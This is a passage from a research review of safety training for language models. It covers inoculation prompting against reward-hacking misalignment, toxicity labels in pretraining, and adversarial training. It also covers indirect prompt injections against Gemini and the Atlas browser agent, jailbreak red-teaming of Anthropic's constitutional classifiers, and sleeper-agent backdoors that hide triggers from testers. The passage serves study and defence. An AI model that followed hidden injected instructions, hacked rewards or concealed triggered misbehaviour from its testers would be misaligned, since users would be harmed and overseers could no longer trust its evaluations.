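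Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models during training that such hacks were allowed reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Ordinary safety training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks on its own.

The timing of the instruction seems to matter. In Anthropic's successful runs, the model had the instruction both when it attempted the task and when it learned from the attempt. When the researchers instead added the instruction to old attempts and trained on those, misalignment remained, especially on the longer tasks. Relabelling existing bad examples may therefore reduce misalignment by less than the headline figure.

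### Steering towards the trait

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait without words. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues describe *preventative steering*, which shifts a model's internal numbers towards a bad trait while it trains. Li and colleagues instead steered their models away from toxicity, and did so during use.

Suppose training on a set of abusive replies would push a model three steps along the direction that represents malice. If the developer steers the model those three steps during training, it can produce the replies with little change to its weights. When the developer removes the steering, the model should return to roughly where it started. Real training involves many directions at once, so the cancellation won't be this exact.

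Steering doesn't depend on a model following an instruction, which could help with models that refuse to play a villain. But the developer needs access to the model's internals and a good measurement of the trait. Wichers and colleagues consider inoculation easier to use because it only requires editing the training text.

### One abusive exchange, three ways

Web pages used in pretraining don't include a user request that developers can edit, so researchers have tried labelling or rewriting the text instead. Suppose a forum page has a post that insults women engineers and a reply that agrees and adds another insult.

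If the developer trains the model on the page as *raw text*, the model learns to predict both posts. It is then more likely to agree when a user types a similar insult.

In the *labelled* version, a marker meaning "toxic" comes before each post. Training still rewards the model for predicting the insults, but now after that marker. When the model is in use, the developer starts the text with a marker meaning "not toxic", which makes the hostile reply less likely. The page still has no example of a good answer to an insult, so the model has to learn that from other text.

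For *abuse followed by a good reply*, the developer replaces the second post with a calm one that rejects the claim. In post-training, the penalty can apply to the calm reply alone. In pretraining, it normally applies to the whole page, so the model still gets better at predicting the first insult but also learns that a calm answer comes next.

Only the labelled version keeps the original exchange and changes its framing. The last version adds a good example, so if it works better, the context may not be the reason.

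### Labels in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labels on a small model with 124 million weights. They put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each training sentence, based on a classifier's toxicity score. When they generated text with the trained model, they started with the "good" marker. The output had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

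The labelled model was about as capable as the ordinary one. Filtering also reduced toxicity, but the filtered model did worse on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Adding labels only in the last half or last tenth of training worked less well than adding them throughout.

Korbak and colleagues then had another model write provocative prompts, using the most successful ones from each round as examples for the next. After ten rounds, the labelled model was much less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was still rising, so a determined user could probably have made it more toxic.

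*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) tested adding plain-English labels to training text, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The researchers let each model continue a prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. Labels reduced this rate by about 61 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for filtering. They had replaced the text they filtered out with an equal amount of clean text, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. The advantage held in a larger model with 8.3 billion weights.

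Nearly all of this benefit came from using the "non-toxic" label again when the model generated text. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, which implies that the labelled models did worse than the filtered ones. The filtered models were also slightly better at recognising offensive text. Labels therefore gave the developer more control over the output, but there is little sign that they improved the models' understanding of toxicity.

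Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that users can also make the model write toxic text by using the "toxic" label. A company can keep users of its chatbot from setting the label, but it can't once it has released the model's weights.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several methods in models with 1.7 billion weights. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had another model add context to those rated 1 to 3 by rewriting them. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

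They turned the worst pages, rated 4 and 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then rewrote those conversations as articles about the ethics involved, which they called moral education. They also scattered warning tags through harmful passages. When the model generates text, a search procedure can discard the continuations most likely to lead to a tag.

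The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests as the researchers added each kind of text.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

After pretraining, all the models had safety training and then brief training on school maths. Before the maths training, almost no harmful requests succeeded against any of them. The table therefore shows how well their safety training survived later training on something harmless, which is useful to know because companies often adapt models for new tasks.

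Maini and colleagues conclude that removing all unsafe text made the model less safe because it never learned how to respond to such text. That may be right, but the safest pages also cover fewer subjects, which could explain the result. The other steps added large amounts of new text as well as new framing. To separate the effect of the framing from that of the extra text, a developer could compare the rewritten pages with the same amount of well-written text on harmless subjects.

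Rewriting can also lose information. The opening of the conversation about the postcard leaves out the town, the year and the fact that people bought such cards as souvenirs. A model trained on many pages like this might learn a suitable tone for talking about lynching without learning much about what happened.

The effect on harmless requests seems small. The researchers found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that looked suspicious, although they mention a modest effect in their introduction. O'Brien and colleagues' later tests on Maini's models are a stronger reason for caution, because the results were mixed.

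### Bad behaviour behind a cue

Labels work because a model can learn to behave badly after one marker and well after another. The same ability can make other methods look safer than they are. Dubiński and colleagues found that models often seemed well behaved in standard tests but became misaligned when a prompt resembled their bad training data. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

Mixing bad examples with good ones can leave misalignment that ordinary questions rarely reveal. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training data, less than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but an instruction to format the answers like computer code raised the rate to 22.3 per cent. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked better. With the coding instruction, 0.41 per cent of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate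 without it.

With inoculation, the added instruction can itself become a cue for the bad behaviour. In one experiment, 90 training examples gave answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later asked their name, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time, while most of the inoculated models almost never did. When the researchers put the instruction back, the inoculated models gave that answer nearly every time. They also often gave it when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. The results varied a lot between training runs, and another inoculation instruction left far fewer cues.

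Harmless instructions can act as cues too. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". They did so especially often when given an instruction that closely resembles the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies. The original GPT-4.1 did not react this way. There is no evidence that Grok had a hidden fault of this kind, but the result shows that an instruction safe for one model may not be safe for another.

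Training a model on its own replies made it less likely to give misaligned answers when it saw the inoculation instruction. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to prompts with the exact instruction 11.6 per cent of the time when it had learned from its own replies, and 21.6 per cent when it had learned from another model's. Including the written reasoning behind each reply also helped in a different model. Anthropic's training had both features, which may partly explain its better results. However, its tests left out the inoculation instruction, so they couldn't show whether it had become a cue for misalignment.

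Researchers have since tried to make the cues narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a more selective form of inoculation, which leaked less of the unwanted behaviour than the standard form in all 36 comparisons, with a statistically clear difference in 33. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue, which should be easy to keep out of ordinary conversations. Every tested instruction containing the word increased misalignment, and instructions that negated it or replaced it with ordinary English words often did too.

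A developer who knows which bad examples a model was trained on, and what surrounded them, can test it with similar wording and formats. This is much harder with data from the web or an outside supplier. Abusive text may also have an obvious cue, since insults in forum arguments usually follow other insults. A model trained on these arguments and plenty of polite conversation could be polite in ordinary tests and abusive only when a user insults it.

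## Does training on attacks make a system robust?

A developer who suspects that a chatbot is abusive only when a user insults it can pay people to insult it, collect the bad replies, and train the model to answer those messages properly. This is *adversarial training*, which means training on inputs designed to make a model fail, paired with correct responses. It usually makes the attacks in the training data less likely to work. People disagree about how well it protects against other attacks and how else it changes the model.

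### The attacker's step and the developer's step

Much of the theory comes from programs that label images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one formula:

min over θ of E_(x,y)~D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. D is the source of these pairs, and E is the average over them. θ is the model's weights. δ is a change that an attacker makes to the input, chosen from an allowed set S. L is the training penalty, which can again be −log p.

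In the *inner step*, the attacker searches S for the change that raises the penalty most. In the *outer step*, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst penalties, and then the attacker searches again.

Suppose a detector has to recognise an insult that an attacker may leave unchanged, misspell or make sarcastic. Here p is the probability the detector assigns to the correct answer, "insulting".

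| Version of the insult | p before | Penalty before | p after | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Misspelled | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Sarcastic | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The inner step picks the sarcastic version, which has a penalty of 1.61. The outer step changes the weights until that penalty falls to 0.36. The misspelled version now has the highest penalty, so the next round uses it. Ordinary training would have used the insult as written, which would have barely improved the detector.

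If the developer could always find the worst change in S, the set of changes allowed in training, a low final penalty would guarantee that no change in S could fool the model often, but it would guarantee nothing about changes outside S. Training a model to resist even a narrow set of changes is difficult. Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best model labelled 89 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46 per cent of small colour photographs.

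### Why language is harder

With images, researchers can define S as all changes that alter each pixel by at most a tiny amount. These changes don't affect what the picture shows, so the old label is still correct. Pixel values also vary smoothly, so the attacker can calculate which way to move each one to raise the penalty. When Mądry and colleagues ran this search from many random starting points, it kept reaching similar penalties, which suggests that it wasn't missing attacks with much higher ones.

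None of this works as well for text. Words have no halfway points between them, so an attacker has to try substituting whole words. If each word in a ten-word sentence has 20 plausible substitutes, the sentence has about 17 trillion versions. A small change can also reverse the meaning. Adding "not" may turn an insult into a compliment, which the detector should let through, so someone has to check the label of every altered message.

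S has no natural boundary either, because an attacker can wrap a request in a story, change languages or spread a provocation over a dozen messages. Developers therefore train on the worst attacks that people or programs happen to find, and much worse ones may exist.

### Three rounds of human attack

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook (2019) paid people to attack a classifier trained to recognise offensive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers tried to write messages that the classifier would mark as safe but that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them, and repeated the process twice. In the later rounds, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one.

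Workers could score up to five points in a game. They averaged 4.56 against the original classifier, 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third.

Workers wrote subtler offensive messages when they had a classifier to beat. Profanity appeared in 13 per cent of a sample of messages written without one, and in none of a sample of first-round attacks. The attacks also relied more on negation and figures of speech, such as snakes hiding in the grass.

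The researchers also trained a classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that workers had written freely. It scored 41.8 on the attacks from all three rounds, while the classifier trained on 3,000 attacks scored 67.6, on the 0-to-100 scale that Meta later used for BlenderBot 3's safety classifier. The improvement therefore came from the kind of message, not just the number.

Next, the workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with an offensive message. Their average score rose back to 2.89, although they now faced the classifier from the third round of retraining. One worker wrote "reading the menu doesnt count" to someone who had just said they loved reading. That reply is harmless on its own, and the classifier had trained only on single messages.

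The share of workers' messages that each classifier flagged better shows how much protection carried over. In the third round, the newest classifier flagged 81 per cent and the original 17 per cent. In conversations, the retrained classifier flagged 22 per cent and the original about 5 per cent. Training on single messages still helped against the new kind of attack, but most attempts got through.

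### Attacking the chatbot itself

In a follow-up, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues had workers talk to chatbots and try to make them say something offensive. They collected 5,784 conversations, which they called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Many workers began by swearing, which existing classifiers caught easily. Open questions about sensitive topics worked better, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest such questions.

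Training on the 2019 attacks did not prepare classifiers well for these conversations. A classifier trained on older data, including those attacks, scored 60.7 on the new conversations. Adding new conversations to the training data raised that score to 80.8 but lowered the score on the 2019 attacks from 85.9 to 83.9.

The researchers then used the classifiers to determine when a chatbot should change the subject, as Meta later did with BlenderBot 3. In 180 hostile conversations, people judged 55 per cent of the chatbot's replies safe without a classifier, 87.2 per cent with the classifier trained on older data, and 94.4 per cent with the one also trained on the new attacks. In ordinary conversation, the chatbot with that last classifier changed the subject in only 0.3 per cent of replies, and people found it about as engaging as the original. But the 180 conversations came from the same project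 as the training data, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot would handle other kinds of attack.

The project also tested the effect of training on friendly conversation. In friendly chats, an automatic classifier flagged 8.1 per cent of the model's replies before this training and 1.8 per cent after it. The improvement did not carry over to attacks, where 57.2 per cent of replies were safe before the training and 55 per cent after it.

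Xu and colleagues concluded that a model needs examples of abuse to learn how to answer it, and Maini and colleagues later concluded the same. Current chatbots go through far more post-training than these earlier ones did, so they are less likely to respond badly to an insult.

### When one failure is too many

For some systems, a single failure could be disastrous. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, studied this problem using a harmless stand-in task. A program wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt.

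The classifier went through three rounds of attack and retraining. Contractors first wrote attacks by hand, and then a language model paraphrased the successful ones. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The tool gave them some of the guidance that attackers can get by calculation when the inputs are images.

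After all three rounds, contractors with the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13 minutes for the original classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The training helped, but a contractor with the tool could still find about 90 failures in a 40-hour week, down from about 185.

The remaining failures that contractors found seemed milder. The worst of ten examples against the original classifier involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one only implied a death, by having a character meet her father in the afterlife. But when the researchers attacked the classifiers using different strategies, they found failures with direct injuries, so the contractors' examples were mild partly because of how the contractors worked.

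A developer who tested the classifiers only on ordinary story excerpts would have concluded that the attack training made no difference. Of about 100,000 such excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of those.

### Instructions hidden in an email

An attacker may never talk to the model directly. An assistant that reads email can come across a message telling it to forward the user's private emails to a stranger. This is an *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in content the model retrieves. It works because models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from text they are only supposed to read.

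Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 2.5 model against such attacks, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The researchers created varied conversations in which the model used tools, such as email, and had access to invented private information. They then used programs to generate thousands of hidden instructions that succeeded against the model. To get correct replies, they warned the model in the prompt not to reveal private information, and kept the replies in which it ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. They then trained the model on the attacked conversations and these replies.

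They tested the result with three automated attacks that each adapted to the target model. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the *attack success rate*, the percentage of attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
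| Actor-Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average success rate fell from about 89 to 42 per cent. Random-looking text almost stopped working, even with the calendar tool, but one of the ordinary-language attacks succeeded with that tool nearly as often as before. The two Gemini versions differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more vulnerable to ordinary-language attacks, because a model that follows instructions better may also be more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

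Hidden instructions developed against Gemini 2.0 worked 92 per cent of the time on that model and 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the newer model's robustness if they had tested it only with these older attacks. Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them.

In the hardest case, TAP attacks using the calendar tool, a simple warning placed after the retrieved text did more than adversarial training. Without the warning, TAP's success rate was 94.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5, which had been adversarially trained. With the warning, it was 6.2 per cent against Gemini 2.5 and 10.8 per cent against Gemini 2.0, which had not had this training. Shi and colleagues recommend adversarial training as one layer among several, including safeguards outside the model.

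### Agents on hostile web pages

Researchers have since trained agents against attackers that improve during training. For example, *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to fill in web forms in a simulator, where another language model predicted the page that would follow each action.

The agent first practised without attacks, mostly on tasks it could complete about half the time. An attacking model then learned to plant a notice in one page per task, such as one telling the agent to press a forbidden reset button. To avoid rewarding the attacker for the agent's own mistakes, the researchers started from runs in which the agent had succeeded. They replayed each run up to a certain point, added the notice, and rewarded the attacker only if the agent now failed. The agent trained on the new attacks, earlier attacks and ordinary tasks.

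| Agent's training | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| Practice on tasks | 79.3% | 54.3% |
| Practice on tasks, then attacks | 81.3% | 57.5% |

This table shows results against the attackers that developed during training. About two-thirds of the agent's improvement against them came in the first stage, before it had faced any attacks. Yet when the researchers skipped that stage, the final agent did almost as well under attack and about 5 points worse without attacks. The benefits of the two kinds of practice seem to overlap, perhaps because an agent that is better at its task is harder to distract. The researchers repeated the tests but trained only one agent, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

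The agent completed 30.7 per cent of tasks against Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that had played no part in the training, up from 23 per cent. This is some evidence that the protection carried over, but the agent still failed more than two-thirds of the time. Some of those tasks may have become impossible, since the simulator could remove a button the agent needed and the researchers didn't check for this. They ran all the attacks in the simulator, and their test in a real browser measured only performance without attacks.

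Another approach is to train a separate guard model to detect hidden instructions. *WARD* (2026) proposes training the guard against evolving attacks, including some that target the guard itself. It notes that existing guards often fail on websites and attack patterns not in their training data.

### Attacks nobody has listed

Critics can accept these improvements and still object that the developer is training only against known attacks. Shi and colleagues largely agree. They used the same three attack programs in training and testing, and they call any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable".

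The best reply is that different attacks often exploit the same weakness. Ziegler and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on handwritten attacks and paraphrases took longer to break with the word-replacement tool, even though their training included no attacks made with it. Gemini's resistance to random-looking text likewise extended to the calendar tool. But its poor result against TAP with the same tool shows that a developer can't assume resistance will carry over. A better test would leave one kind of attack out of training and then measure how often it succeeds.

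Another reply is that training makes attacks take more work, even if it can't stop them all. The extra time the contractors needed supports this, but the Gemini results are less clear. With the calendar tool, TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best instruction against Gemini 2.0 and only 2,160 against Gemini 2.5. An attacker can also reuse a successful instruction on many people, which reduces the work per target.

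### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training could also make a model worse at its ordinary work. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that in some tasks no model can be both highly accurate and highly robust.

Their example has one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue points to the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. Together, the weak clues are right more than 99 per cent of the time, but the attacker can make them point to the wrong answer by shifting each one slightly.

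Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 items right. The strong clue is wrong for five items, so the model must follow the weak clues on at least four of those five. An attack makes the weak clues wrong for every item. On the 95 items where the strong clue is right, the strong and weak clues again conflict, and the model again follows the weak clues at least four times out of five. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the 95 right, or 19. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p and the model's ordinary error rate is e, its accuracy under attack can't exceed e × p/(1 − p). A model that uses only the strong clue gets 95 per cent right with or without an attack, so it is robust but about four percentage points less accurate on ordinary items.

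The proof is sound, but it may not apply to real tasks. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in this example doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, because it changes so much of the evidence that the item looks as if it belongs to the other class and the original label may no longer be correct. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict is "not intrinsic" to image classification, because images of different classes in standard collections are far enough apart for a model to be both accurate and robust.

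Results with language are mixed. After three rounds of attacks, the 2019 classifier's score on ordinary Wikipedia comments dropped from 83.3 to 78.0. The classifier trained on freely written insults lost only about one point, so most of the drop seems to come from the attacks. Ziegler and colleagues found no loss on ordinary stories, and Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss in Gemini's general abilities. A direct test would compare two copies of Gemini 2.5 that differed only in their attack training. It would also have to count the harmless requests each copy refuses, because a model can become overcautious without losing any ability.

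### When training hides the fault

A model may also learn to hide a fault from the people testing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly whenever a particular trigger appeared in the input. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour survived standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the fault.

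Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and sometimes when a similar phrase does. Testers who don't know the exact phrase find some of the similar ones and train the model to write secure code in response. The training penalty falls whether the model loses the behaviour altogether or keeps it only for the exact phrase, and the testers can't tell which has happened.

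Hubinger and colleagues' result may not apply to most models, because they planted the fault and most models don't have such a precise trigger. Ziegler and colleagues' results are also somewhat reassuring. Attacks that beat their final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones that training had not fixed. But this evidence covers only failures that the attackers found, and models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples can learn narrow cues that nobody intended.

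A developer can measure this risk by planting a known trigger in a copy of its own model and giving the copy to a red team that doesn't know the trigger. The developer can then train the copy on the attacks the team finds and try the trigger again. If it still works, a clean result from the same team on the real model is weak evidence that the model has no hidden faults.

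## Can simulated hostility replace the real thing?

A developer can get hostile material from real users, paid red teamers, programs that search for attacks, or language models asked to write it. Only the material from real users is fully real-world input. If the other sources work just as well, a developer can prepare a model to handle abuse before releasing it to the public.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Cost | People exposed |
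|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | High, for the product they use | Wide, but rare attacks may be missing | Little to collect, a lot to label | Users, bystanders, and staff who read the messages |
| Paid red teamers | Real people, but with an assigned goal | Depends on the recruits and their instructions | High | The testers |
| Search programs | Real faults, often in unlikely wording | Many variations on whatever earns a reward | Mostly computing | Few, mainly staff who review the results |
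| Model-written text | Depends on the instructions and examples | Whatever the developer thought to describe | Low per example | Few, mainly staff who check it |

Developers often combine these sources. A paid tester may use a model to draft attacks, and a model may write thousands of variations on a trick that one user invented. Data that a developer calls synthetic can therefore still be based on people's ideas.

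### Abuse in a chat window

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people typed over two weeks into a public demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. About 7 per cent were toxic. The researchers trained the same small classifier on different collections of labelled text and tested each version on messages from the demo.

A classifier trained on six older collections combined, which included social media posts, scored 42.7 on the 0-to-100 scale used for Meta's safety classifier. When trained on other messages from the demo, it scored 72.1. The difference was much larger for *jailbreaks*, messages that trick a model into giving replies it should refuse. The classifier recognised 5.1 per cent of them when trained on the older collections and 83.5 per cent when trained on the demo's messages.

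Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how people write. People usually state their views on social media but ask questions or give instructions when using a chatbot, so a toxic message to a chatbot can look like a friendly request.

The comparison favours the demo's messages, because they came from the same two weeks and the same four labellers as the test data. But ConvAbuse, an older collection of abuse that people had directed at earlier conversational programs, gave a score of 51.6, better than all six collections combined. That score varied considerably between training runs, but it suggests the setting in which people write can matter more than the amount of text.

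Meta got a similar result when it retrained its safety classifier on BlenderBot 3's conversations. Both projects used classifiers that were small by current standards. Developers now also build classifiers from full language models, which have already been trained on many kinds of conversation and may need fewer real examples.

### Real tricks, invented messages

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took ideas from real conversations. It searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for harmful requests that users had disguised, and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each. About 17,000 messages yielded 5,688 distinct tactics. Samples of 500 messages from three existing safety-training collections each yielded 66 to 84 tactics.

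A larger sample will contain more tactics, so the average per message is a fairer comparison. Real users' messages combined about six tactics each, while messages in the safety-training collections combined about two. However, the researchers had kept only messages that got a harmful reply from a lightly protected model, and this selection probably favoured more elaborate messages.

They then had models rewrite direct harmful requests using a few of these tactics at a time. The finished collection had 262,000 pairs of requests and replies, all written by models. It also included harmless requests that looked like attacks, so that a model would not learn to refuse everything unusual.

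The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 200,000 of these pairs and a set of ordinary instructions. New attacks of the same kind succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a model trained on the ordinary instructions alone. Jailbreaks from a separate set written by people succeeded 14 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent. That smaller improvement is better evidence of general protection, because those jailbreaks came from a different source than the training data.

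The model learned to resist attacks without training on the users' original messages. It is less clear whether it needed the users' tactics, because the training experiments varied the kinds of request but not where the tactics came from. A comparison with PAIR, a program in which a model invents and revises its own attacks, suggests that real users' tactics mainly add variety. PAIR was about as good as the method using real tactics at finding one successful attack on GPT-4. When the researchers asked for up to five different attacks within 30 attempts, the average success rate was 60 per cent with real tactics and 45 per cent with PAIR.

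### Training data written from rules

Anthropic relied much less on users' messages to build a safeguard against requests for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers built from Claude models. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the guarded model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

The researchers began with a *constitution*, a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed any refusals.

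Next, the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known attack methods and had it write new attacks. The ordinary harmless messages came from contractors, not from Claude's users.

In automated tests on attacks left out of training, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

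This is strong evidence that model-written training data can work, though the method still drew on attacks people had invented. Anthropic had also assembled the test attacks itself, largely from published techniques and its own red teaming, so it needed outsiders to find out what it had overlooked.

### What human attackers found

Before that automated test, Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total and estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public product.

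The testers found problems that better training data would not have fixed. Some got high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the automatic grading. One tester's apparent universal jailbreak was due to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it over a week. The system held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline.

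The demo was in some ways easier to attack than a system in normal use. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and update its defences.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that gets answers to only some of the questions also exposes a worrying gap. In nine reports from the paid exercise, participants obtained at least half the usual detail on more than six of the ten questions.

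Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them. They assume for illustration that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60 per cent of the time. The chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores other sources of help, but the general point is reasonable for weapons. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that insults someone, because one bad reply is enough to do the harm.

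### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that because the classifiers judged requests and replies separately, attackers could make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation. Human testers found 13 serious faults in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one.

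To reduce the computing needed, the researchers added a probe that checks every exchange using the guarded model's internal computations. It passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier that uses more computing. The final system used 3.5 per cent as much computing as the old safeguards and refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. The researchers compare this with the earlier figure of 0.38 per cent, but in their own tests the old design refused only 0.073 per cent, so the refusal rate improved less than that comparison suggests.

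In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious fault in the final system and no universal jailbreak. At the old design's rate, they would have found nearly four serious faults. The lower count is encouraging, but the difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

The choice of testers also matters. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

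The classifiers still trained mainly on synthetic data, though apparently with some human attacks added, since the researchers mention testers whose exchanges had been used in training. They used real conversations to decide how suspicious an exchange must look before the system blocks it, and to measure how often it refuses ordinary users. They also suggest that training data more like real traffic could improve the classifiers.

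### Programs that learn to attack

Automated attackers can try far more variations than people can. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker built to test Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that reads pages and acts for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to plant instructions that divert the agent from its task.

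The attacker can try each idea in a simulator, which returns the agent's actions and reasoning, and revise the attack before committing to it. This gives OpenAI's program an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

In one example, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that the program found strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. But it published no success rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much the agent improved.

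Fortune (2025) reported in October that several people had already found attacks that worked on Atlas and posted them on social media. OpenAI says it can feed techniques used by real attackers into its automated testing, but it does not expect the problem ever to be fully "solved".

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated methods succeeded more often than people on most of the security challenges it examined, especially those that rewarded systematic searching. People sometimes did better when a challenge called for a new idea.

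A program can also find a real fault using an attack that nobody is likely to try. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Microsoft's experience, simple methods often work as well as attacks calculated from a model's internals, and sometimes better. Real attackers tend to prefer the simple methods, which also spread more widely on online forums.

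Microsoft's red team usually tests the whole product, because the filters, databases and other software around a model can introduce or prevent failures. The team also plays ordinary users who run into problems by accident. This matters for distressed users, who may need a careful reply but aren't trying to get past any safeguards.

Many red teams seem to know little about such users. Red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) rarely used research on users and gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. Many also distrusted automated tools. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) criticises earlier automated methods for adding styles of attack without considering who would send them. Its own method writes attacks from the points of view of expert testers and ordinary users.

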